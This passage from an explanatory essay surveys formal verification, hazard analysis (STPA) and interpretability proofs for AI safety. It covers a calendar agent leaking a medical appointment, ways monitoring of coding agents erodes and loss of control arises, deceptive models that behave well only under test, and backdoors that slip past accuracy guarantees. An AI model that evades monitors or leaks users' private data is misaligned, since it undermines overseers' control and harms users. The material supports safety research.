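$$\big(f(c)-D_{\text{target}}\big)^2+\lambda\max\big(0,\ c+\kappa f(c)-C_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. At a concentration of 8, a dose of 900 milligrams would break the limit by about 1.9 and incur a penalty, while a dose of 700 would incur none. The penalty acts only on inputs that come up in training, so a verifier still has to check the rest.

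A programmer could also enforce the limit with one line of code that cuts any larger dose down to (C_safe − *c*)/κ. That would rest on the same assumptions about the patient and need no verification of the network. Verification adds the knowledge that the network will never output a dose above the limit, so the cap will never be needed. That knowledge matters more for a robot, because replacing an unsafe action with a safe one may stop the robot from doing its job.

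### A small verified module beside a large model

The dosing network is tiny, but robots use large pretrained models to interpret images and instructions, and verifiers cannot handle those. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) divide the robot's controller in two. In their design, FEARL, a large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, combines that list with readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. They verify only this small network.

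Each property forbids certain actions for certain sensor readings. If *s* is the sensor reading, *z* is the list from the large model and *R* is a dangerous region of readings, then

$$s\in R\ \Rightarrow\ \text{action}(s,z)\notin A_{\text{unsafe}}\quad\text{for every } z.$$

Because the property covers every value of *z*, proving it doesn't require examining the inside of the large model. Even if that model misreads the image completely, it can only output a different *z*.

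The indoor robot uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle along 11 rays spread over the 180 degrees in front of it. One of its five properties is that the robot must not drive forward if the middle three rays all measure 20 centimetres or less. The other four forbid driving forward or turning towards a close obstacle on one side. An outdoor robot has ten properties, which require it not to drive out of its area.

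Training did not produce a small network that obeyed these rules everywhere, so Corsi and colleagues used a verifier to map the regions where the trained network does obey them. Inside those regions, the robot carries out the network's action unchanged. Elsewhere, a program called a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. In their simulations, there were no violations in any task with the shield on (see table).

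| Task | Share of inputs certified | Runs with a violation, no shield | Success, no shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The off-the-shelf model's success rate fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only 1.13% of its actions. Corsi and colleagues also tested the shield on a physical robot. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs with or without the shield, but it collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none of the 18 runs with it. That result is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15% with the shield.

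"Certified" means less here than in the dosing case because the verifier only samples points. For the simulated tasks, it guarantees with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. How often a robot encounters that 0.5% depends on where its readings fall, and real scans cluster because neighbouring rays tend to hit the same wall. If all the readings in the first indoor task fell evenly within 1% of the input space, Corsi and colleagues' formula would guarantee only that violations in the certified region occur in at most about 39% of steps.

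The rules also leave gaps. At 20 centimetres, neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart, so a chair leg would block one ray at most. Every indoor property requires at least two blocked rays, so none would apply. The physical robot's scanner also covers only one horizontal slice of the room.

The proof does not cover the large model, which may misunderstand the instruction or choose the wrong destination. The robot will then travel to the wrong place without hitting a wall. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table. Distance readings don't reveal that mistake, so ruling it out would require a property about the large model's judgement.

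### The general proposal

The dosing controller has the three parts that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, as the drug equations do. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as a concentration below the limit. A verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in that world model. In one version, a powerful AI system proposes actions and a gatekeeper allows only those that pass the verifier.

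Besides ranking verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. The scale for world models runs from having none, through a black-box simulator, to models that experts have fully audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The scale for specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people want in every context. Both cases above use hand-written rules for limited properties, which are level 3 of 7 on the specification scale.

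Their case starts from the weakness of testing. Tests miss rare failures, and they can mislead if a deceptive system behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Other industries have gone beyond trial and error. About a quarter of the American bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4%.

The proposal also does not require anyone to understand the AI system. A gatekeeper checks its output, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a model of the world may be simpler than a system that acts well in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong chess player.

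Their best argument is that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that a regulator or a rival can challenge them. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37% for a proof covering 1,000 steps.

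They also argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, people can build a sufficiently accurate world model. This is less convincing because the system needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas the verifier's model has to be right about every plan it approves.

### Does the world model carry the risk?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to prove that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

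Harmful DNA is a harder case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that would verify that the risk from a given genetic sequence is below some bound. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a proof, a buyer could not easily check that their machine matched the one described in it.

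In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says the three-part design moves the problem without solving it, because someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong.

Martínez Suñé, who supports the proposal, points out that it does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, narrows the DNA example. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This is far easier to prove, but the board would still have to decide which sequences are harmless.

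Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the most general reply, which is that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. The dosing proof does this by assuming that none of the old drug disappears.

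This works when the range of possibilities is narrow enough to leave some actions provably safe. Pharmacologists have equations for how drugs leave the blood, but nobody has anything similar for how people respond to persuasion. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model that allowed for every possible human reaction would include a harmful reaction to almost any message, so the gatekeeper would have to block nearly everything. So the critics are right about open-ended chatbots for now, but their objection is much weaker for dosing controllers or software.

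### What Safeguarded AI became

The largest attempt to carry out the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under Dalrymple at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind gatekeepers, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only that way. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

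ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and now considers that assumption false.

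Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure, including code that runs on millions of Android devices. A further call offers £2.5–3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026 according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page. The programme ends in 2027.

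ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not concede the critics' point about the physical world. But the programme has moved to a field where the world model is easier to write, because a programming language, unlike a human body, has exact rules. There is also good precedent for this work. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, some of it running on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers.

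Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust in the results will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which Dickson identified as the difficult part in 2024. ARIA is therefore spending part of its money on tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions before they rely on a proof.

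## A calendar agent: deriving rules from a hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method safety engineers use to find what could go wrong before anyone writes a specification. It treats a system as controllers and the things they control, and looks for commands that could lead to harm. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) adapts STPA to derive two rules for an AI agent that manages a calendar. An agent is a language model that can call other programs, or tools, and choose which one to call next. A separate program would enforce the rules on every call, so they would hold even when the language model made a mistake.

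### A leak with no attacker

The agent has one tool that lists all calendar events with their details, one that changes an event and one that sends an email. Its job is to resolve conflicts whenever the user edits the calendar. In the example, the user adds an appointment for STD treatment at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

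The leak came from using the tools together, although each worked as intended. The first tool put the appointment's title into the language model's context, and the model drew on that context to write the email.

Doshi and colleagues point out that a second language model screening outgoing emails might not recognise a title as sensitive, and that an attacker would need to get past it only once. Asking the user to approve every action also works badly, because people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them.

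### From stakeholders to two rules

The derivation has five steps:

1. Identify the people the agent affects. These are the user and the other people at the user's meetings.
2. Ask what they value. The user values privacy, and the others value hearing about changes in time.
3. Turn each value into a loss. Private information leaks, or news of a change comes late.
4. Look for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
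5. Decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements to prevent them.

The first requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user authorises it. The second is that the agent promptly tells the other attendees whenever it changes an event. A program can't check either requirement directly, because it has no definition of "private" or "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues refined each one into a specification.

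The first specification is a rule about information flow. An event's details are private to people who are not attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that is private to its recipient. One way to write this is to let *R*(*d*) be the set of people who may see an item *d*. If the agent derives a message *m* from items *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, then

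$$R(m)=R(d_1)\cap\dots\cap R(d_n),$$

and the agent may send *m* only to people in *R*(*m*). The user and Bob may both see the work meeting, but only the user may see the medical appointment. An email that draws on both is therefore for the user alone, and the program can block it without knowing anything about diseases.

The second specification is a temporal rule, a rule about the order of actions. After each change to a calendar event, the agent must directly send one email to every attendee. The program can check this from the sequence of tool calls.

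The two rules conflict if applied strictly. The agent chose 3 pm because of the medical appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. The first rule therefore forbids telling Bob the new time, but the second requires an email to him. More generally, once a language model has read the whole calendar, anything it writes could depend on any part of it. Doshi and colleagues suggest several ways around this, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email or using approved templates, but someone still has to decide that the new time is safe to share.

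Their design makes room for such decisions by sorting actions into four tiers:

- The blocklist contains actions that the program always refuses, such as passing private data to the email tool.
- The mustlist contains actions that it requires, such as emailing attendees after a change.
- The allowlist contains actions that it permits without asking the user, such as the first notification to each attendee after a change.
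- The last tier contains actions that the user must confirm, such as including private information in an email.

The program also needs a way to tell which data are private and which tools can send information to other people. Agents commonly connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which offers only optional hints about this. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to have labels for what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. A label could be "unsure", which would trigger a request for confirmation.

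### What the check covered

Doshi and colleagues described this design in Alloy, a language for modelling software, and used its analyser to search for leaks. The analyser tries every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules, it found none. It also confirmed that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants. This second check was needed because rules that blocked everything would also have passed the search for leaks.

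The Alloy result is weaker than the proof about vancomycin, which covered any number of doses, because a longer trace could still contain a leak. It also covers only a model of the tools and their rules, and not the language model. This matters little for the two rules, since the program would apply them whatever the language model produced. Incorrect labels are a bigger problem. If a tool mislabels the appointment's title as "public", the program will let it through, and the Alloy result will still be true. Doshi and colleagues had also not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

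They chose a narrow agent because they consider it hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent, which might do a very wide range of things. The same difficulty arises in formalising "never give harmful advice" for a chatbot. They argue that narrow agents are easier to secure and still useful for routine office work.

Even for this narrow agent, the two rules leave a lot out. An agent that moved every meeting to 3 am and told everyone about it would satisfy both. Neither rule covers rescheduling important meetings or overwriting events, which Doshi and colleagues mention as risks. The first rule checks only emails, so the agent could still leak the appointment by adding "moved because of a clinic visit" to the meeting's description, which Bob can probably see in a shared calendar. The labels could prevent this leak, but only if someone had labelled the editing tool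 as one that passes information to other people.

### STPA in full

The full version of STPA, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe in a handbook for engineers, has a step that should reveal such gaps. They start from the observation that accidents can happen when no component has failed. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the sensors on them produced false signals. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements didn't include it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

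The analysis has four steps, which the handbook illustrates with an aircraft's brakes:

1. The analysts list the losses to prevent, such as injury or damage to the aircraft, and then the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. It should be something the designers can influence. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material.
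2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down the diagram and feedback comes back up. People appear in it too, so the flight crew commands an automatic brake controller, which commands the brakes.
3. They take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. The handbook gives four kinds of unsafe control action, and each one that the analysts find becomes a constraint on the controller.
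4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect.

The table applies the third step to the brakes and to the calendar agent's emails.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Automatic brakes | Emails from the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking after landing | Bob hears nothing about the new time |
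| Given when harmful | Braking during a normal take-off | The email mentions the medical appointment |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Braking too late after touchdown | Bob gets the email before the user has agreed to the change |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Braking stops while the aircraft is still too fast | Does not apply, because sending an email has no duration |

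For the fourth step, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, sort loss scenarios into four classes. Their example is an engineer at Google who should return a faulty online service to its previous version, but the service stays as it is:

- The engineer sees the errors but decides not to act, perhaps because no customer has complained.
- The feedback is wrong, perhaps because the monitoring system tests a part of the service that still works.
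- The engineer gives the command, but it never reaches the service because of a temporary freeze on all changes.
- The command arrives, but the service refuses it to avoid overwriting somebody's emergency repair.

A 2021 outage at Google shows why the feedback deserves as much attention as the commands. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that used less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota from that figure as designed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it sent no notice that the cut was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage.

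Doshi and colleagues go from losses to harmful behaviour without setting out a control structure or the four kinds of unsafe action. If they had asked when *changing an event* would be harmful, they would probably have identified the meeting that must not move, and perhaps the revealing description. Engineers can turn the answers into specifications, as in this case, or start the claim tree of a safety case from the hazards.

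### Are the four kinds complete?

Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", and for a given command they are right. If the controller doesn't give the command, the only possible problem is that the command was needed. If it does, the only possible problems are that the command is wrong in itself (which includes braking too hard or in the wrong direction), comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time.

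This is useful because people forget whole categories. None of the ten properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks concerned timing, and one of the near collisions Bak and Tran found happened because the system reacted too late.

But the guarantee applies only to commands on the diagram and losses on the list. If the diagram omits the tool that edits events, the analysts won't ask the four questions about it. Moving an important meeting doesn't count as unsafe unless the loss of such a meeting is listed. Even for a command on the diagram, the analysts have to think of the circumstances in which it would do harm, because the four kinds don't supply them. The handbook suggests that an analyst who notices a dangerous command that leads to none of the listed hazards should consider adding one. It also warns that a control structure does not usually capture physical relationships,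 such as a fire spreading between neighbouring parts.

One experiment happens to show how much an STPA depends on its diagram. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model carries out the analysis. The model lists the controllers and their commands, and ordinary code then creates four slots for each command, one for each kind of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a kind. Given the same system description and settings, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 48 entries and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced 248. At four entries per command, GPT-4o had listed 12 commands and Claude Sonnet 4 had listed 62, yet both analyses were complete in the handbook's sense.

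The system analysed in that comparison was the tool itself. Tetteh and colleagues argue that a hazard-analysis program can itself be a hazard, for example if it invents a safety standard or sends out a report with unresolved errors. They used STPA to derive eight rules for running such tools, including logging every call to the model and treating the system description as untrusted. They then had models analyse the tool to see whether they would produce the same rules. A pair of stronger models covered all eight, and a weaker pair covered three.

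That is weak evidence that the rules follow from the analysis, because the models' instructions already contained all eight. In one run without rules in the instructions, the weaker pair covered six, which suggests that the hazards are fairly obvious to a model examining an AI tool. The scoring matched keywords, and longer descriptions tended to produce more matches. Tetteh and colleagues also report that coverage jumped under the strongest set of rules in an earlier experiment, but not when they repeated it under more controlled conditions. They had no human expert analyses for comparison, so the number of hazards the models missed is unknown.

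### How well hazard analyses find hazards

The older methods start from failures. A fault tree begins with an accident and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts consider how each component could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team considers how a system could deviate from its design. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with these and similar methods, STPA found everything the others found and much more, at a much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so comparisons by other people carry more weight.

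Those comparisons are less one-sided. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, and they found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The experiment supports the claim that STPA finds more, although Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted requirements, and a longer list doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents. The results contradict the claim that STPA takes less time, at least for beginners.

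*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system and compared the outcome with an earlier STPA of the same system, which had found 14 inadequate commands or events (Sulaman et al., *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*). The 2017 paper concluded that the two methods gave similar results. But it compared only one analysis per method, so the skill of the analysts could easily have hidden a difference between the methods or created one. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail.

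None of this shows what share of the real hazards a method finds, because nobody has a complete list to compare with. Researchers sometimes use an expert's analysis instead. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* did this for Net-HARMS, another method that looks at whole systems. Individual participants did poorly against the experts' list, but their combined findings matched it significantly better. The experts were two of the study's authors, so the list may reflect their way of using the method. Even so, the result is a good reason to have several people analyse a system separately and pool what they find.

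Google's experience is the best evidence that STPA finds faults that matter. At SREcon EMEA (2025), Klein described its engineers' analysis of a system that publishes road closures on Google Maps. The design was already approved and ready to ship when the engineers found seven critical flaws in 26 hours of work. Thomas and colleagues also report that on several occasions STPA identified a critical flaw weeks before it led to a major outage. These confirmed predictions are stronger evidence than a long list of possible problems. But Google's accounts don't include the number of flaws its analyses missed or a comparison of STPA with another method on the same design.

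### Loss of control as a problem of the whole system

Researchers have recently used STPA to study loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Tests for this risk usually examine the model, for example whether it can deceive its developers or tends to. A hazard analysis also covers the people and software around the model.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists how AI could cause each part of a simple control loop to fail. The parts include the controller's decisions, its picture of the situation, the sensors and the delays between them. An AI system could work exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard if the people in charge received late or misleading feedback. The paper applies the list to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor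 chats. It leaves out groups of agents, systems that modify themselves and whether an AI system has the right goals. Many of the most serious concerns about loss of control involve one of these.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. The researchers used public documents to describe a typical company, and assumed that it already monitored the agent, restricted its access and had people review its code. One of the eight hazards they identified was that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe action that leads to this hazard is shutting down the agent too late, which might happen because the warning waits in a queue or the decision to act on it takes too long. A test of the model can't detect this, because a model that is under control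 at a company that reacts in seconds could be out of control at one that takes an hour.

They also used two related methods. In the first, they treated companies' published safety policies as design documents and looked for missing parts. Nobody in the published record had clear responsibility for four tasks, including reporting incidents and ordering a pause. The record named someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have filled these gaps internally.

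With the second method, they asked how safeguards could weaken while everyone did their job reasonably well. They found four ways:

- Exceptions to the rules build up, reviewers have more code to read and staff turn off alerts that never find anything, so all the safeguards weaken together.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent's code and tests gradually become the standard by which people and programs judge its later work.
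- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

These are possibilities that follow from a reconstructed diagram, and nobody has shown how often they occur, so Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank them. They also say other analysts would probably have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. Language models suggested many of the scenarios, which may have affected what the researchers considered. The method behind the four patterns assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

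An auditor with access to a company could check whether the patterns are real. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring the time between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures would help an attacker.

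## Proofs about small transformers: choosing claims about a model's mechanism

The hazard analyses above treat an AI model as a box that issues commands, but people can also choose claims about what happens inside the box. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights, the procedure the network follows. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether knowing that procedure lets people prove that a network answers well without trying every input. Knowing the procedure does make this possible for a very small network, but every part that the explanation leaves out weakens the proof.

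### Picking the largest of four numbers

The network that Gross and colleagues studied is a transformer, the design behind language models, with only one layer and one attention head. An attention head gives each item in the input a weight, then adds up information from the items in proportion to the weights. The network's task is to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and it outputs a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starts, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

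The property to prove is a lower bound on that figure. If *N* is the number of sequences that the network answers correctly, the claim is

$$\frac{N}{64^4}\ge b$$

for some *b* as close to the true accuracy as possible. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, almost 17 million of them. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the input would multiply the sequences by 64, and four was the longest input for which the researchers could feasibly do this.

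To find a shorter proof, the researchers worked out how the network does its job. Its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Adding one to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 50, 20 and 49, the head puts over three quarters of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so 50 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but few sequences contain only numbers that small. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy was 99.93%.

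The first shortcut relies on the head producing a weighted average. A mixture of 12 and 20 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So if the network outputs 50 whenever the input ends in 49 and the other places hold 50s and 12s, or 50s and 20s, it also outputs 50 on the original sequence. The proof then has to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, taking the worst case for their order. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. This is below the network's true accuracy because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever it cannot show that the answer is right.

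A second shortcut relies more on the explanation. Because small numbers get so little attention, the proof can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one case and assume the most harmful of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
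| Group the small numbers, but add up the errors more crudely | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

### What the unexplained parts cost

A proof has to assume the worst case for everything it doesn't explain, as a verifier does when it stores only a range for each number. This greatly weakened the guarantee even when the unexplained part had very little effect. The last number in the input affects the scores slightly through a direct path, in addition to its effect through the attention head. Gross and colleagues replaced this direct effect with its main pattern plus a limit on the remainder. The guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003% with a crude limit, but was 63.3% with a more careful limit on the same remainder.

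The errors also compound. The head's attention scores form a 64-by-64 table whose rows are so alike that a single list of 64 values can summarise the finished table with only a small error. But the table is the product of four smaller matrices, and summarising each of those first leaves four small errors. In the worst case, these combine into an error orders of magnitude larger than the one that actually occurs, which makes the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

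This is a problem for larger models, which have dozens of layers instead of one. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but this would give up the guarantee.

Better explanations gave better proofs. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose attention table was closer to the simple pattern. A weak guarantee can therefore be a sign that the explanation is incomplete.

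The property is still a modest claim about behaviour. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows almost 800,000 wrong answers and doesn't identify them. A network with a backdoor triggered by a few rare sequences could have the same guarantee.

### Certifying a circuit

Most interpretability research makes claims about part of a network. A circuit is a set of parts that supposedly produces some behaviour on its own. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing every other part at a constant value and checking, on a sample of inputs, that the answers stay about the same. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the sample with a proof that compares the circuit with the full network. The work, from February 2026, certifies three properties:

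- **Input robustness:** with the other parts fixed, the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's for every input in a small region around each chosen example.
- **Patching robustness:** at the chosen examples, the outputs stay close whatever values the other parts take, as long as some input in a stated region could produce those values.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary parts, in one of four senses that range from weak to strict.

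The networks were small image classifiers from the verification competition's benchmarks, and the circuits had about 5 to 66 parts. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that the usual sampling method found, depending on the set of images, stayed faithful throughout the regions around their examples. All of the certified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. Finding a certified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

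These mechanistic properties have the firmest grade of assurance, but proving them establishes less than a reader might expect, as a toy example in the same work shows. A network receives two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and always outputs *x*₂. One of its six parts computes *x*₂ by itself, so that part is a complete circuit. Another part computes *x*₁, and a third computes *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Combining these two results with ⊕ also gives *x*₂, and neither can be left out, so the two parts form a second circuit. Both circuits match the network on every input, even though they describe different calculations. The proof shows that a set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the network depends on them, and a person still has to work out what the parts mean.

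### Reading a language model through a stand-in

Verifiers can't yet certify circuits in large language models. Researchers instead train a replacement network to imitate one stage of the model's computation, using units called features that are rarely active and easier to label. One feature might respond to text about pathogens. They then treat the labels of the active features as an account of what the model is doing.

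That account can be no more accurate than the imitation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about growing a pathogen in a culture. The most active features describe pathogens, so a safety auditor who relied on them would block the request. After a small rewording that keeps the meaning, the most active features describe workplace culture, so the auditor would allow the request.

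They looked for such changes in five open models with up to about 2 billion parameters, comparing the 20 most active features before and after rewording. In the least stable case, a replacement network for GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym left only eight or nine of the 20 in the worst layer, and having another language model rephrase the sentence left about two. The most stable replacement, also for GPT-2, kept about 16 after the synonym swap and about 11 after the rephrasing.

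A changed reading may still be correct, because the model itself may have processed the new wording differently. Ladner and Althoff found that the predicted next word also changed for 21% of the single-synonym swaps. To distinguish this from poor imitation by the replacement, they compared the replacement with the original directly. For each layer of GPT-2, they used a verifier to bound how far apart the two outputs could be for any internal state in a region around an example. The bound was substantial in every layer and grew in the later ones. Attacks also found larger actual differences in the later layers, so the looseness of the verifier's bounds can't fully explain the growth.

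When Ladner and Althoff retrained one replacement network to keep this gap small, the certified limit fell by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in place, which Ladner and Althoff attribute mainly to GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording.

The proofs also cover one layer at a time. They can be joined into a proof about the whole model only if every possible output of one layer falls inside the region that the researchers checked for the next. At the layer they retrained, the regions were about five times too small. The researchers built the regions from sampled inputs, so an unusual input could also produce an internal state outside them.

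Even if the replacement network imitated the model perfectly, two other problems would remain. It may have no feature for something dangerous, so inspecting its features won't reveal the danger. Feature labels can also look sensible without meaning much. Ladner and Althoff cite work in which labels for replacement networks of untrained models with random weights scored about as well as labels for those of trained models.

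The claim "No feature related to deception was active" is much weaker than it sounds. A precise version would specify the layer, the range of inputs and the permitted error. Someone would still have to show that the feature affects the model's behavior by changing it and observing what happens.

### Properties mined from activations

A program can also propose properties without any human explanation. It runs a network on many inputs, records which units are on and off, and looks for combinations that always accompany a particular answer. Researchers called these combinations neural activation patterns in 2023, and a 2025 tool called Prophecy extracts rules from them. For an image classifier, a rule might be that the answer is "dog" whenever units 3 and 8 are on and unit 11 is off.

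Such rules are easier to prove than most properties. A mined rule specifies whether some of the units are on or off, so the verifier has fewer cases to check. If the rule fixes every unit, the verifier doesn't need to split the problem into cases at all. The program also proposes only rules that its data support, so many of the candidates are true. Because the rule's condition is about units, nobody has to define a dog in pixels. One rule can cover many pictures that look different, whereas a local robustness proof covers only pictures close to a given one.

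However, a rule describes whatever the network does, including its mistakes. Given enough customers with two overdrawn accounts, a mining program run on the bank's network from the first section would find that the output is 0.07 whenever all three units are off. The proof takes one line, but this property is the fault that caused an overdrawn customer to be told they had £70.

A person who read that rule might notice the problem, and a monitor could flag inputs that match no known pattern. Both are good uses of mined properties. But a long list of proved rules is not evidence of safety unless someone can explain how each one relates to harm.

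### How much of a frontier model must people understand?

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models completely by dividing them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

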